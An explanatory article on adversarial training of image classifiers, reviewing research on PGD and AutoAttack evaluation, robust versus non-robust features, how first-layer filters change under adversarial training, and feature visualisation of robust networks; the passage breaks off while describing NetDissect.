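# Do robust feature extractors transfer between adversarially trained and clean networks?

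## Adversarial training and the two questions about transfer

Adversarial training makes neural networks, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An ordinary classifier learns from unaltered photographs. In adversarial training, an attack first alters each photograph slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's current error, and the network then learns to label the altered version correctly. A network trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs but far fewer on attacked ones. Since 2019, researchers have combined layers from these networks with ordinarily trained layers to find out which layers make a network resistant.

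A *clean network* here is one trained on unaltered images, and a *robust network* is one that went through adversarial training. (Papers on the subject also call the clean kind natural, standard or non-robust.)

### From small filters to class scores

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which take an image as a grid of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights, often covering 3 by 3 pixels across the three colours. The layer slides each filter over the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values at every position and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, so each filter produces a map of where its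 pattern occurs. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to each map, usually one that sets negative values to zero.

The next layer applies its filters to those maps instead of to pixels. Two stacked 3-by-3 layers cover a 5-by-5 patch of the image. Further layers, together with steps that shrink the maps, widen the patch until one number late in the network depends on most of the image. At the end, a fully connected layer computes one weighted sum per class, called a class score or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. If the network is cut at some depth, the layers before the cut are the front and the layers after it are the back. The front on its own is a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector or map of features.

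People most readily reuse a network's early layers. Edges, colour contrasts and simple textures occur in photographs of nearly everything, so filters learned from a million images will usually work for a task with a few thousand. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) describe the usual recipe, which is to train a source network where data is plentiful and then adapt it to the new task with a little retraining on the small dataset. The simplest version keeps the weights fixed, or "frozen", in every layer except the last. The recipe works well for accuracy on ordinary images, but resistance to attack doesn't necessarily transfer with the layers.

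### The training objective and one step of the attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, bounded in size by ε and chosen to make a network make a mistake. The most common bound, on the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each colour value separately. With ε = 8/255, no colour value can change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice.

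Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, (x, y) an image and its label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and L the loss, which increases as the prediction gets worse. For each image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can cause. The outer minimum is over the weights, which training adjusts to make this worst-case loss low. Clean training uses the same expression with δ fixed at zero.

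Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x^{t},\,y)\right)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every value up or down by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

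For CIFAR-10, the settings were ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, with seven steps from a random starting point. A colour value of 120 in the original photograph, for example, can move anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and the gradient there is positive, the step raises it to 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient is negative, the step lowers it to 125, which is already within the allowed range. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the resulting image. After seven steps, training updates the network's weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary example.

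That last step needs justification because the perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any gradient-based attack.

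### How weak attacks overstate robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and the measurement depends heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% robust accuracy under a single gradient step of full size, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty, all at ε = 8/255.

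Measured robustness also depends on which network was used to compute the perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step perturbations on a clean copy of the network and tested the robust network on them, accuracy was 86.0%, hardly below the 87.3% on unperturbed images. A mixed network could therefore look robust only because the perturbations were computed on a different network.

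The conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for adversarially trained networks and badly elsewhere. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. The fixed step size can leave the attack stuck at a mediocre perturbation however many steps it takes. The loss causes trouble when a network assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, because the gradient shrinks towards zero and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision, so a network can appear robust merely because its logits are large. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits of one published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant was enough to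 make PGD work again and give a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

To fix this, they proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps, then halve the step size and return to the best point so far when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, is a gradient attack of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% for 13 classifiers.

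AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists one network whose accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when the evaluation added perturbations computed on the older network it was built from. A network with borrowed layers is also built from earlier networks, but few of the layer-swapping experiments use those networks to compute attacks.

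### Reference values, in 2019 and in 2026

Shafahi and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks that are convenient baselines. Their clean network has 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The robust network, which they took from Mądry and colleagues, has 87.25% and 45.84%. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by just under eight points and raised robust accuracy from zero to nearly half the test set. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, clean accuracy fell more and robust accuracy rose less.

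This loss of clean accuracy was typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with clean networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the average loss was 8.52 points.

Robust accuracy has risen a lot since 2019. In spring 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel instead names a modified version of the same network as the leader, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now lists that version at 73.10% after a stronger attack. Progress on the leaderboard seems to have paused, since Bunzel found no model there newer than 2024.

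On ImageNet the usual bound is half as large, ε = 4/255. Bunzel gives the top RobustBench entry as 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust, but this entry has the same modification that inflated the CIFAR-10 network's result, so the true figure may be lower. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list an unmodified network of the same type at 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images. In their figures for properly trained robust networks, a hundred-step PGD attack overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 points for that network and by 4.3 for a smaller one. Much larger training runs may achieve higher robust accuracy. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, claims 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images.

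| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack and bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, CIFAR-10 | 95.01% | 0.00% | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Clean, CIFAR-100 | 78.84% | 0.00% | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Shafahi and colleagues |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 59.87% | 22.76% | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Shafahi and colleagues |
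| Leading entry, CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack, 8/255 | RobustBench |
| Large robust network, ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Reznik and colleagues |

A mixed network is best compared with the networks it was built from, rather than with the record robust accuracy of 73.71%. For example, if a mixed network from 2019 had 30% robust accuracy, it kept about two thirds of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network it came from.

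### Robust and non-robust features

Why should the two kinds of training produce different layers at all? The most influential answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

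$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

It is robust, or more exactly γ-robustly useful, if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attack has done its worst to every image within the permitted set of perturbations, here those bounded by ε:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

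A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every γ, even γ = 0. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and a permitted perturbation can shift its value by 0.8 on any image. The correlation under attack is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the feature now misleads the classifier. If the perturbation could shift the value by only 0.1, a correlation of 0.4 would remain.

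Clean training lowers the loss with any feature that correlates with the label, fragile or not. Adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile features, because the inner maximisation finds perturbations that change them and raise the loss. The evidence Ilyas and colleagues give for this account includes a dataset rebuilt from robust features. They do not claim that the account explains every adversarial example, and they concede that their formal definition is looser than the intuitive idea, because it admits odd combinations of a robust feature with a useless one.

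The definition does not specify a layer, so a feature may be the output of one first-layer filter or of the whole network up to its last layer. This matters for transfer because two networks could have nearly the same early filters and differ only in how later layers combine them, or they could differ from the first layer on.

### Two questions and two mixed networks

Researchers move layers between networks to try to answer two questions. The first is whether robust filters work on clean images and keep their robustness in another network. The second is whether filters from clean training can work in a robust network.

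Each question calls for a different mixed network. Robust filters are tested in a network with robust early layers and clean later layers. Shafahi and colleagues made one by retraining the last layers of a robust network on clean images. Testing clean filters requires the reverse arrangement, with clean early layers and robust later layers.

There is some reason to expect the two to behave differently. The bound ε limits the change in the pixels but not the change in the features that the front produces. A clean front may turn a pixel shift of 8/255 into a very large shift in its features. If an attack can push images of two different classes to the same feature values, no back can label both correctly. A robust front should pass on a smaller disturbance, although the back could still magnify it. However, clean training picks up robust features along with fragile ones, so a clean front might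 contain everything a robust back needs, if the back can learn to ignore the rest. Neither argument gives the size of the effect.

The order of training also matters, because the half trained last adapts to the other. For example, a network with a clean front and a robust back can be built in two ways. One is to freeze the front of a clean network and train a new back on it adversarially, so that the back can learn to discount fragile features. The other is to freeze the back of a robust network and retrain the front on clean images, but the clean loss does not penalize the front for passing fragile features to the back. The robust accuracy of the two resulting networks could differ widely.

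| Mixed network | Half trained last | What high robust accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Robust front, clean back | Back, on clean images | Robust features protect a back that has never met an attack |
| Robust front, clean back | Front, on attacked images | Early layers can learn enough robustness to shield a fixed clean back |
| Clean front, robust back | Back, on attacked images | Clean features contain enough stable information for a robust classifier |
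| Clean front, robust back | Front, on clean images | A robust back stays robust even when its inputs come from clean training |

One can also join the front half of one trained network to the back half of another without training either further. Low accuracy is then hard to interpret, because the order of filters within a layer is arbitrary. The seventh feature map of one network may be unrelated to the seventh of another, so the back half may fail only because its inputs are in the wrong order. A stitching layer, a small linear map trained between the two frozen halves, can correct for that.

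## How first-layer filters differ after adversarial training

Exchanging clean and robust filters only makes sense if they differ, and the first layer is the easiest place to check. Its filters multiply pixel values directly, so researchers can view them as small images and calculate how a perturbation changes their output. The weights of deeper filters are much harder to interpret.

### Filters that threshold single pixels

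The most extreme change appeared in a small network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the attack could change each by up to ε = 0.3, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. After clean training, the network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but a single full-size gradient step reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

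Mądry and colleagues then inspected two of these robust networks, which differed only in their random starting weights. In the first layer only three of the 32 filters were in use, and each of those had just one non-zero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge, because its output depends on a single pixel. It multiplies the pixel's value x by a constant α, the layer subtracts another constant β, and the non-linear function (here ReLU) replaces any negative result with zero:

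$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. A black pixel gives 0. The attack can raise the pixel to 0.3 at most, which still gives 0, so the perturbation disappears. The same holds for any pixel below β − ε = 0.2. A white pixel is less safe, because the attack can lower it from 1 to 0.7 and the output from 0.5 to 0.2. Two thresholds together can protect both kinds of pixel. If the next layer subtracts ReLU(x − 0.7) from ReLU(x − 0.3), the result is always 0 for a pixel that started black and always 0.4 for one that started white:

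| Original pixel | After the attack | ReLU(x − 0.3) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The three surviving filters do have different thresholds, although Mądry and colleagues do not say whether the second layer combines them in this way.

The last two rows of the table show why this cannot work in general. An attack can make a mid-grey pixel look either black or white. Such pixels are rare in MNIST but common in photographs, so wherever the threshold lies, many of a photograph's pixels will be within ε of it, and an attack can push them across. Thresholding also discards the shading that distinguishes fur from skin, or a cheek from a nose. A smaller ε helps only a little, since many of these differences in shading are only a few grey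 levels.

Even on MNIST, the filters alone did not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image. They describe the attempt only briefly, so it is weak evidence, but later experiments with smoother filters and fixed front ends also gave less robustness than adversarial training.

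### Smoother filters on ImageNet

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) provides the most detailed look at first-layer filters for photographs. It compares clean and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial training used an ℓ2 bound of 3, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes to an image's colour values instead of limiting each value separately. The robust ResNet-50 had 57.90% accuracy on clean images and 36.11% under the training attack, compared with 76.13% and 0.35% for the clean ResNet-50.

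Of the three networks, AlexNet has the first-layer filters that are easiest to inspect, because each of the 64 covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Chen and colleagues matched every clean filter with the robust filter whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. The robust filters looked much smoother than the clean ones, with fewer abrupt jumps between neighbouring weights. Robust edge filters were often black and white where the clean ones were colourful, and the robust set was less varied. The first-layer filters of GoogLeNet and ResNet differed in similar ways.

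Chen and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. A row of weights (1, 1, 1) has a total variation of 0, and (1, −1, 1) has 4. The mean across convolutional layers fell from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet, from 18.35 to 19.96. These averages are weak evidence about the first layer, and the side-by-side comparison of AlexNet's filters is more convincing. The averages include the deeper layers, and total variation also falls if all the weights in a filter shrink by the same factor, which leaves the pattern unchanged.

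Chen and colleagues also tested whether the smooth filters block noise. They took images that both AlexNets classified correctly, added mild random noise to every pixel, and measured how rough each feature map was with and without the noise. In the clean network, the noise passed through the first layer and made its maps rougher. In the robust network, the first-layer maps stayed almost as smooth as before, even though the network had never been trained on this kind of noise. They infer that most of the noise removal happens in the early layers.

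### How far an attack can move a filter's response

Random noise is much easier to block than an attack. If a filter has weights w₁ to wₙ, a perturbation δ changes its response, before any non-linear function, by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ bound each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. The attack does best by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which gives

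$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i\Big| \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

This is the single gradient-sign step that Mądry and colleagues used as their weakest attack. It gives the exact maximum for one linear filter but only approximates it for a whole network.

A 3-by-3 filter that averages its patch has nine weights of 1/9. One that detects vertical edges can have weights of −1/6 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1/6 on the right. The absolute weights add up to 1 in both, so an attack at ε = 8/255 can move either response by about 0.031. On a patch of medium brightness, the averaging filter has a response of 0.5, and the attack can change it by about 6%. If the right column of the patch is brighter than the left by 0.1, the edge filter has a response of 0.05, and the attack can change it by about 63%. The attack can erase or reverse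 an edge with a contrast below 16 grey levels, since it can move each side by 8. A strong edge with a contrast of 0.5 is fairly safe, because the response is 0.25 and the attack can change it by about 13%.

The absolute change in a filter's response matters less than the percentage change, because the next layer can rescale any response. A filter is therefore hard to disturb if its response to real images is large compared with the sum of its absolute weights. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so their contributions add up in a smooth filter, which gives them weights of the same sign. If the weights alternate in sign, most of the image cancels out, but the contributions of a perturbation designed to match those signs still add up. Adversarial training would therefore favour smooth filters.

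The same calculation shows why the noise test overstates robustness to attacks. An AlexNet filter has 363 weights. If they were all equal, the filter would average its inputs, reducing independent random noise by a factor of about 19, the square root of 363. But an attack that raises every input value by ε would still raise the average by the full ε.

The bound applies to one filter at one position. An attack cannot reach it at every position at once, because a pixel on the right of one patch is on the left of an overlapping one. The bound also doesn't cover how deeper layers process the change.

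### Less variety in the first layer, more in the deeper ones

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, studied far more networks. They collected 71 robust networks, covering 13 architectures, from the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Together these contain about 616 million 3-by-3 filters. For comparison, they trained a clean network of each architecture, except on ImageNet, where they used published networks because their own clean training worked poorly.

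They measured filter quality in three ways. Sparsity is the share of filters in a layer whose weights are all close to zero, which means below 1% of the layer's largest weight. Orthogonality compares the filter banks that produce different feature maps, and runs from 0, if all the banks are multiples of one another, to 1, if no two overlap. The third measure, variance entropy, starts by finding the nine basic patterns that best describe how a layer's 3-by-3 filters vary. If pattern i accounts for a share aᵢ of the variation, the entropy is

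$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i\log_{10} a_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one pattern accounts for all the variation in the filters, and log₁₀ 9, or about 0.954, if all nine patterns account for equal shares. Two patterns with half the variation each would give 0.301. A higher value is not always better, since a layer of random, untrained weights also scores close to the maximum.

The robust networks generally had fewer near-zero filters, more varied patterns and less overlap between filter banks. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among clean filters, while the variation among robust filters was spread more evenly. The differences were largest in the first layer and the deepest ones. In the last convolutional layer of one wide CIFAR-10 network, many of the clean filters were little more than blurs, while the robust filters had much more structure.

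The first layer changed in the opposite direction. Clean first layers had the usual mixture of patterns, whereas almost all the robust ones had many filters that only compute a weighted sum of a single pixel's three colours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters act as thresholds, as on MNIST. They plotted the responses to a photograph of a cat with and without an adversarial perturbation, and found that different filters removed the perturbation from different regions, such as the cat or the background. So a partial version of the MNIST trick does seem to appear in natural images. But a ReLU threshold removes a perturbation by outputting zero, which also removes whatever the image contained there.

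Chen and colleagues found robust filters less diverse in the first layer, and Gavrikov and Keuper also found less variety there. The gain in diversity comes from deeper layers, so the two results do not conflict.

The robust first layers still look different in the two papers, with smooth edges in AlexNet and single-pixel filters on CIFAR-10. Filter size must explain some of this, since a 3-by-3 filter has little room for a smooth pattern. The training attack may also matter. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can change a filter's response by at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of its weights. On an evenly lit patch, a filter with one weight of 1 and a filter with 363 weights of 1/363 give the same response. An ℓ∞ attack can shift both responses by ε, but an ℓ2 attack can shift the second by only ε/19. Spreading the weights out therefore helps against the ℓ2 attacks that Chen and colleagues used in training,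 but not against the ℓ∞ attacks used in the other study. Neither paper tests this explanation.

Clean ImageNet networks scored very well on the quality measures but are not robust, so diverse filters are evidently not enough for robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured the divergence between the distributions of clean and robust filter patterns, which was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.01 on ImageNet. One possible reason for the difference between datasets is spare capacity. The CIFAR networks had about 9 million 3-by-3 filters on average, against 2 million for the ImageNet networks, and clean training on an easy dataset may leave many of them unused. Adversarial training is harder and may use more of them. Diversity would then be a by-product of a harder task and not a cause of robustness. These results don't show what happens in the first layer on ImageNet, because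 most of those first layers have larger filters, which the study left out.

### Smoothing the filters of a clean network

If smooth filters cause robustness, smoothing a clean network's filters should make it more robust. Haohan Wang and colleagues tried this in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They reasoned in terms of spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness alternates across an image. Broad shapes have low frequencies, while fine texture and pixel noise have high ones. Sliding a filter over an image multiplies each frequency in the image by the strength of that frequency in the filter, so a smooth filter, which contains little of the high frequencies, weakens them. This argument applies directly only to the first layer, because later filters do not act on the image itself.

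They took a trained ResNet and added to each first-layer weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

Copies of the outermost weights replaced the missing neighbours at the border. All other layers stayed unchanged, with no retraining. The attack bound in the results, ε = 0.03, is roughly 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.09 |
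|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Clean, smoothed with ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Clean, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Robust | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Robust, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

The strongest smoothing lowered the clean network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its robust accuracy by 8.3 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 14.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 40. Smoothing also made the robust network less accurate at ε = 0.03, the perturbation size used in its training. At ε = 0.09, the smoothed clean network was more accurate than the unsmoothed robust one, but the difference hardly matters because both were below 8%.

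The 8.3 points could underestimate or overestimate how much smoothness helps. The later layers had learned to work with the original filters, so retraining those layers might have recovered some accuracy. But the update also enlarges the filters as it smooths them. With ρ = 1, a filter of nine equal weights becomes nine times as strong. That could inflate the logits and leave PGD without a usable gradient, the failure that Croce and Hein described. One reason to suspect this is that the smoothed network's robust accuracy barely fell when ε tripled. Haohan Wang and colleagues themselves concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

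A better test would apply the preference for low frequencies during training, so that all the layers can adapt. The hypothesis is that low-frequency features are harder to attack. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues that robust networks rely on these features, while clean networks depend more on high frequencies. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this hypothesis in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained both to classify images and to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex, which makes a network somewhat more robust without adversarial training. To find which frequencies a network relied on, they attacked it and measured how much of the successful perturbations lay in each frequency band.

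Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and more strongly with reliance on a middle band that matters for human object recognition (0.98). Shao and colleagues then trained new networks, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only a chosen band kept its spatial structure. Steering towards the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Steering towards low frequencies helped a little, although it changed the networks' frequency reliance far more than matching the cortex had. The experiment did not set first-layer filters directly, but if smooth filters protect a network by blocking high frequencies, steering towards low frequencies should have helped more.

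### Fixed front ends

One can also design the first layer by hand, freeze it, and train the rest of the network on clean images. Dapello, Marques and colleagues did this in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), using a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They had compared 30 networks with recordings from macaques and found that networks whose features better predicted V1 responses were also more resistant to very small attacks (a correlation of 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than the other 27.

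VOneNet replaces the first block of a standard classifier with 512 channels of Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out towards the edges. The sizes, orientations and stripe widths follow distributions measured in monkeys. Half the channels then apply a ReLU, and the other half compute a quantity that does not depend on the exact position of the stripes. To imitate the variability of real neurons, the block adds random noise to each output during both training and use, with more noise where the response is stronger.

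Noise can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient samples at every PGD step. They reported mean accuracy over attacks with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 bounds at two strengths. All of these attacks were weak, and even the larger ℓ∞ bound was only 1/255, a quarter of the usual bound for ImageNet.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under weak attacks |
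|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| VOneNet without the noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% |

VOneNet had much better clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network and nearly matched it under attack, but only for attacks this small. Its accuracy eventually fell to zero as the attacks grew. The third row is more informative about the filters, because it shows that the fixed front end without noise scored only about 4 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50. Smooth filters don't seem to be what helps either, since removing the high-frequency Gabor filters lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, though clean accuracy also fell by 4.7 points. The filters did help when combined with noise, since adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 after its first block gave less than half of VOneNet's total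 gain on a combined measure of attacks and common corruptions.

Later experiments with this front end have mostly tested other kinds of robustness. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) put it in place of AlexNet's first layer and trained on blurred images, which barely changed how well the network recognised images restricted to certain frequencies. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) switched the noise off when adapting VOneNets to smaller images, and tested robustness to common corruptions such as blur, not to adversarial attacks.

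Dapello and colleagues also trained a VOneNet with noise and switched the noise off for the attack and the test. It kept more than half of its gain in accuracy under attack. The VOneNet trained without noise gained only about 4 points, although it had the same kind of front end at test time. The difference must come mainly from the later layers, which had learned from noisy features in one network and noise-free features in the other.

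## What the features respond to: visualisation, inversion and rebuilt images

Researchers cannot tell what a deeper filter responds to from its weights, as they can with a first-layer filter, so they search for images that activate it strongly. The unit they try to activate can be one feature map (also called a channel) or one number in the vector that the network computes just before its last layer.

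### Feature visualisation and its smoothing tricks

Feature visualisation performs this search by optimising the pixels. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used its simplest form. Let R(x) be the vector before the last layer and R(x)ᵢ one of its components. Starting from an image x₀, which can be a photograph or random noise, they look for the change δ that solves

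$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

The network's weights stay fixed. Each step computes the gradient of R(x)ᵢ with respect to the image's colour values, rescales it to a length of 1 and adds it to the image. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps. If the unit were a single linear filter, the gradient would equal the filter's weights at every step, and the procedure would draw the filter onto the starting image. But a deep unit's gradient depends on the current image, so a faint curve that appears early can influence everything the later steps add.

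The procedure is almost a PGD attack, but it maximises a unit's activation instead of the loss and allows a far larger perturbation. A step of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a grey level. The 200 steps can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to 200, while the adversarial training used a bound of ε = 3.

This similarity probably explains why the simple form fails on clean networks. It easily makes the unit's response large, but the resulting image often looks like the starting image or contains patterns that nobody can identify. The gradient of a clean network includes many fragile directions, and the optimisation follows them as an attack does.

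Earlier researchers therefore added smoothing tricks. Some tricks shift and rotate the image at random between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after a small movement and discourages pixel noise. Others blur the image or the gradient, or restrict the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. All of these improve the pictures, but each adds an assumption about what images should look like, so a viewer can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network. The tricks also have limited success near the output, where Engstrom and colleagues found pictures of units in a clean VGG16 network hard to recognise even with random shifts and rotations.

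Robust networks can largely be visualised without these tricks. Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. It had 92.39% clean accuracy and 81.91% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, against 98.01% and 4.74% for a cleanly trained counterpart. Using plain gradient steps to increase a unit's activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different photographs and from noise, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Increasing one unit's activation added stripes, and increasing another's added red limbs. Results on the full ImageNet were similar. Adversarial training presumably makes units insensitive to most small changes in the image, so only large, visible changes can raise their activation.

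### Larger structures, simpler concepts

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, visualised whole channels at several depths of clean and robust versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 by maximising the sum of each channel's activations. The images for deeper layers of the clean networks had small, cluttered patches of colour. The robust networks' images had clearly larger structures and none of this clutter.

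They judged this by eye, from four randomly chosen filters per layer, but they also tested the idea on altered photographs. A median filter removes fine texture and weak edges while keeping strong outlines, and after it was applied several times, the robust networks became more accurate than the clean ones. Gaussian blur also softens strong edges, and the clean networks remained more accurate on blurred images. On images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, the robust ResNet-50 had 11.08% accuracy and the clean one 6.90%. These networks were only mildly robust, since their training used a single gradient step with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255.

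Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of first-layer filters also covered deeper units, used a method called NetDissect that needs no visualisation. It runs a network on images in which people have outlined about 1,400 concepts, grouped into objects, parts, scenes, textures, colours and materials. For each channel and concept, it compares the region A where the channel is active with the region B that people marked:

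$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a channel is active on 100 pixels, stripes cover 150, and the two overlap on 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score.

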